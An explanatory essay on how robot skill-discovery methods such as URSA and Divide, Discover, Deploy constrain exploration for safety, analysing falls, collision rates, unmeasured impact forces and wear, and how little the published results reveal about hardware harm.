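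The program keeps a repertoire of 4,096 feature pairs. It picks one at random, varies it slightly and sets the result as the robot's target for 250 steps, or 12.5 seconds. Five hours of continuous data would cover about 1,440 attempts. As the robot moves, the program adds the features of each safe state to the repertoire and removes the entry closest to its neighbour. The repertoire gradually spreads out, much like the archive in novelty search.

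Meanwhile, a second program uses the data to train a world model and improves the policy on imagined stretches of motion, each 15 steps long. It solves the problem

maximize V(s, z), subject to ‖(1 − γ)ψ(s, z) − z‖ ≤ δ and C(s, z) ≤ 0.

Here s is the robot's state and z is the requested skill. V is the expected total reward, which mainly favours walking forwards. The first condition keeps the robot's predicted average features, (1 − γ)ψ, within a distance δ of the skill. The second uses a cost critic, C, which predicts how much unsafe behaviour will follow.

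URSA found gaits ranging from a low crawl to quick, coordinated walking. In simulation, its skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as the methods it was compared with. The researchers then disabled joints and whole legs on the real robot to test whether it could cope by switching gaits. URSA did better than DayDreamer, a method that learns a single gait, in three of the five damage tests.

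This was not a test of unrestricted novelty seeking, because the robot was rewarded for walking forward and not for discovering new skills. The researchers list the lack of a discovery reward as a limitation, since the robot can only explore skills it has already come across. A novelty reward could have pushed it further from ordinary walking.

A person still had to bring the robot back whenever it left the test area. Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix reports the number of falls, interventions or repairs.

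### What URSA counts as safe

In the main experiment, a state is safe if a score for how upright the robot is, u, exceeds 0.7. The cost at each step is

c = 0.7 − u.

The critic adds up the expected future costs, discounted by a factor of 0.995 per step. If the total is close to rising above zero, training gives more weight to reducing the cost and less to walking and following the requested skill.

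Because the cost can be negative, time spent upright can make up for a fall. Suppose a level robot has a score of 1 and a robot on its back a score of 0. Each step on its back costs 0.7, and each level step earns a credit of 0.3. If the robot falls, lies there for n steps and then stays level, the total remains at or below zero as long as

0.995ⁿ ≥ 0.7.

This allows about 71 steps, or 3.5 seconds. A robot that gets up quickly can therefore fall without breaking the condition. It would still lose the walking reward while it was down, which also discourages falling.

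A second version of URSA, designed to follow speed commands, has a stricter cost function. It adds up the shortfalls below 0.7 in four posture scores, for the torso, hips, upper legs and lower legs. Scores above 0.7 don't reduce the total, so any predicted fall makes it positive.

Only safe states enter the repertoire, so if the robot lands on its back, the program won't store that posture as a skill to repeat. It does keep the fall in the training data so that the model and the critic can learn from it. The critic can't reliably prevent the first falls, because it has hardly any examples at that stage. The researchers suggest learning the boundary of the safe set from data as well, instead of defining it by hand.

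### Learning skills in simulation first

Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, did the risky early exploration in simulation. They trained 2,048 simulated copies of the four-legged ANYmal-D, then ran the finished skills on a real one without further training. They observe that rewards for diversity don't account for whether a behaviour is safe or even physically feasible, and that many skill discovery methods therefore produce overly aggressive behaviour.

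Their method divides the robot's state into parts, such as position, turning rate and body height, and chooses a diversity reward for each. For position, they used METRA, which earlier experiments had used on a simulated cheetah. It learns a map φ of the robot's states and rewards each step by

(φ(next state) − φ(state)) · z,

where z is the direction of the requested skill. The reward grows with the distance covered on the map in that direction, so METRA favours moving as fast as possible.

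As training progresses, Cathomen and colleagues switch to a different reward,

1 / (1 + 10 × ‖φ(next state) − φ(state) − z‖²),

which is highest when the robot moves exactly as far as z specifies. If z has a length of 0.2, a step of 0.2 in the right direction earns 1, and a step of 1 earns about 0.14. Under the original reward, the longer step would earn five times as much as the shorter one. A search for diverse positions therefore doesn't have to favour the fastest movement.

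The researchers also added a "style" reward for standing level at a normal height, moving smoothly and keeping the body, thighs and shanks off the ground and other objects. Penalties for high torque and for exceeding the joints' limits applied to every skill. They trained the robot five times with the style reward and five times without it, keeping the penalties in both cases. The table shows how often parts of the simulated robot touched something they shouldn't have.

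| Body part | Steps with contact, no style reward | Steps with contact, style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Shanks | 0.75% | 0.12% |
| Thighs | 4.04% | 0.03% |

This is good evidence that the style reward reduced unwanted contact in simulation, and that general limits on torque and joint movement had not been enough. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeking diversity, because both versions sought it.

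On the real robot, an operator selected the skills by hand. The robot walked while tilting its body and crouched while turning. Cathomen and colleagues describe these skills as safe to deploy but publish no data on falls, contact forces or repairs from the hardware. The operator may also have avoided the worst skills.

### Collisions during a task and with a box

The researchers then used the skills in simulation to make the robot reach points up to 15 m away over rough ground. A second policy, trained on the task reward, chose which skill to use at each moment. The table compares a hand-tuned walking controller with three sets of self-discovered skills, all trained with the style reward and penalties. DIAYN, Eysenbach and colleagues' method, rewards skills that a separate network can tell apart.

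| Source of the movements | Reached the goal | Body collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| METRA | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Hand-tuned controller | 87% | 5% | 8% |

DIAYN's robot never collided because it hardly went anywhere. Its skills had about one twenty-fifth of METRA's spread in position. METRA's robot travelled widely and collided often, although its results varied greatly between training runs. The combination covered nearly as much ground as METRA with few collisions, so a robot can move in diverse ways without colliding often.

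A policy trained on the task reward alone, without any ready-made skills, never learned to walk properly and ended 99.6% of its attempts in a body collision. In this experiment, a robot that was bad at its task collided far more often than one using well-chosen diverse skills.

Handling an object was harder. Cathomen and colleagues placed a 10 kg box in the simulation and rewarded the robot for skills that changed the box's position and orientation. The robot seldom reached the box, and the pushing skills it found often relied on forceful collisions. Adding a curiosity reward from random network distillation didn't help, because the reward faded before the robot discovered how to interact with the box.

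In another attempt, a higher-level policy steered a robot that could already walk, and the policy earned METRA's reward for moving the box to different places. The policy learned to push the box effectively by running the robot into it, which the researchers consider unsafe for a real robot. This fits the prediction that rewarding new object positions can favour hard contact.

The walking policy could also explain the collisions, because it had never trained with a box and had no gentler way to move one. A policy rewarded for pushing the box to a particular spot would probably have run into it too. The researchers did not test this or measure the force of the collisions.

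### What a ban on falling leaves out

Most of these safety rules concern posture or whether a contact occurs, not how hard it is. Suppose a 12 kg robot hops and comes down from a height of 10 cm while staying perfectly level. If its legs absorb the landing over a distance d, the average force on them is

F = mg(1 + h/d),

where m is the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the height of the drop. With d = 2 cm, the force is about 700 N, or six times the robot's weight. With stiff legs that give only 5 mm, it is about 2,500 N. Both landings are equally safe by URSA's definition, because the robot never tilts.

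URSA's reward includes penalties for speed, mechanical work and lack of smoothness, but their weight is 0.001, compared with 5 for forward speed. The terms may differ in scale, so the penalties could matter more than the weights suggest. None of the penalties measures contact force.

Cathomen and colleagues' penalty for unwanted contact has a similar gap. It is the same whether a thigh brushes the floor or slams into it, and it doesn't apply to the feet, so it doesn't discourage hard stamping. Their limits on torque and joint acceleration should discourage some violent motions, but a heavy robot with modest torque can still hit a box hard once it has built up speed.

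Nygaard and colleagues' stability score comes closer to measuring force because it includes variation in the body's acceleration. A hard landing shakes the body and lowers the score. But the sensor sits near the middle of the body and the score covers a whole walk, so one sharp knock to a foot may have little effect.

None of these rules covers slow wear either. A robot that walks in a crouch can stay upright and avoid unwanted contact while its knee motors work against its weight for hours. Torque penalties discourage this, but detecting the wear would require records of motor temperature, current or play in the gears. An impact penalty, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, would address hard landings but not crouching.

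### What the limits cost in variety

A rule can also exclude useful behaviour. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot learned in simulation to walk on its elbows while upside down. URSA would not store such a gait because the robot isn't upright. This is a small loss for an undamaged robot, but a robot that could no longer use its feet might need such a gait.

URSA's two safe sets probably differ in how much variety they remove. The first requires only that the robot stay upright, which leaves room for gaits with the torso close to the ground. The second also requires certain hip and leg positions, so it probably excludes some of those crawling gaits. The researchers used the two sets for different tasks, so we cannot tell from their results how much variety the stricter one removes.

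In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen and colleagues encouraged symmetric behaviour by adding mirrored copies of the robot's experience to its training data. This made the skills easier for a person to understand. For example, the robot turned equally well in both directions. But when the researchers wanted it to lift individual feet, mirroring suppressed the skill. Without mirroring, the robot learned to lift one foot but not the other three.

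The style reward, however, improved how well the robot followed its commands. With it, the score for matching the requested direction of movement rose from 0.27 to 0.68, out of a maximum of 1, and the score for turning rose from 0.56 to 0.72. A robot that drags its thighs along the ground probably can't control where it goes very well, so a modest safety rule like this one may increase the number of usable skills. These scores don't measure how many strange but possible movements the reward removed.

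### Why the harm rate is unknown

Researchers have good reason to set limits before an expensive robot starts to explore, so hardly anyone sees what an unrestricted search for novelty would do to it.

Other curiosity-driven robots raise the same difficulty. A separate controller kept Frank and colleagues' iCub within set limits, and the Sawyer arm that Pathak and colleagues trained had no control over how hard it hit. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* also mentions that Sharma and colleagues (2020) used skill discovery on real four-legged robots without a task reward. Cathomen and colleagues describe the resulting skills as simple walking with some undesirable movements, but this is a judgement about quality and doesn't measure harm.

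Even five hours without a breakage would be weak evidence of durability. If a robot made 1,440 independent attempts in that time and never broke, the true breakage rate could still be as high as about 1 in 480 attempts, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that explored continuously for a week would break about 100 times. Wear makes the estimate even less certain, because later attempts strain older parts.

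Researchers could keep the limits in place and still test whether diversity adds to the risk. They could train one robot for diversity and another for a single task, under the same limits, and compare how often each fell and how hard it hit the ground. The URSA experiment came close to this design. Its version of DayDreamer was URSA without the requirement to follow different skills, and the researchers trained both on the same type of robot. They published the rewards and the damage tests, but not a count of falls from the same runs, which would have allowed a direct comparison.
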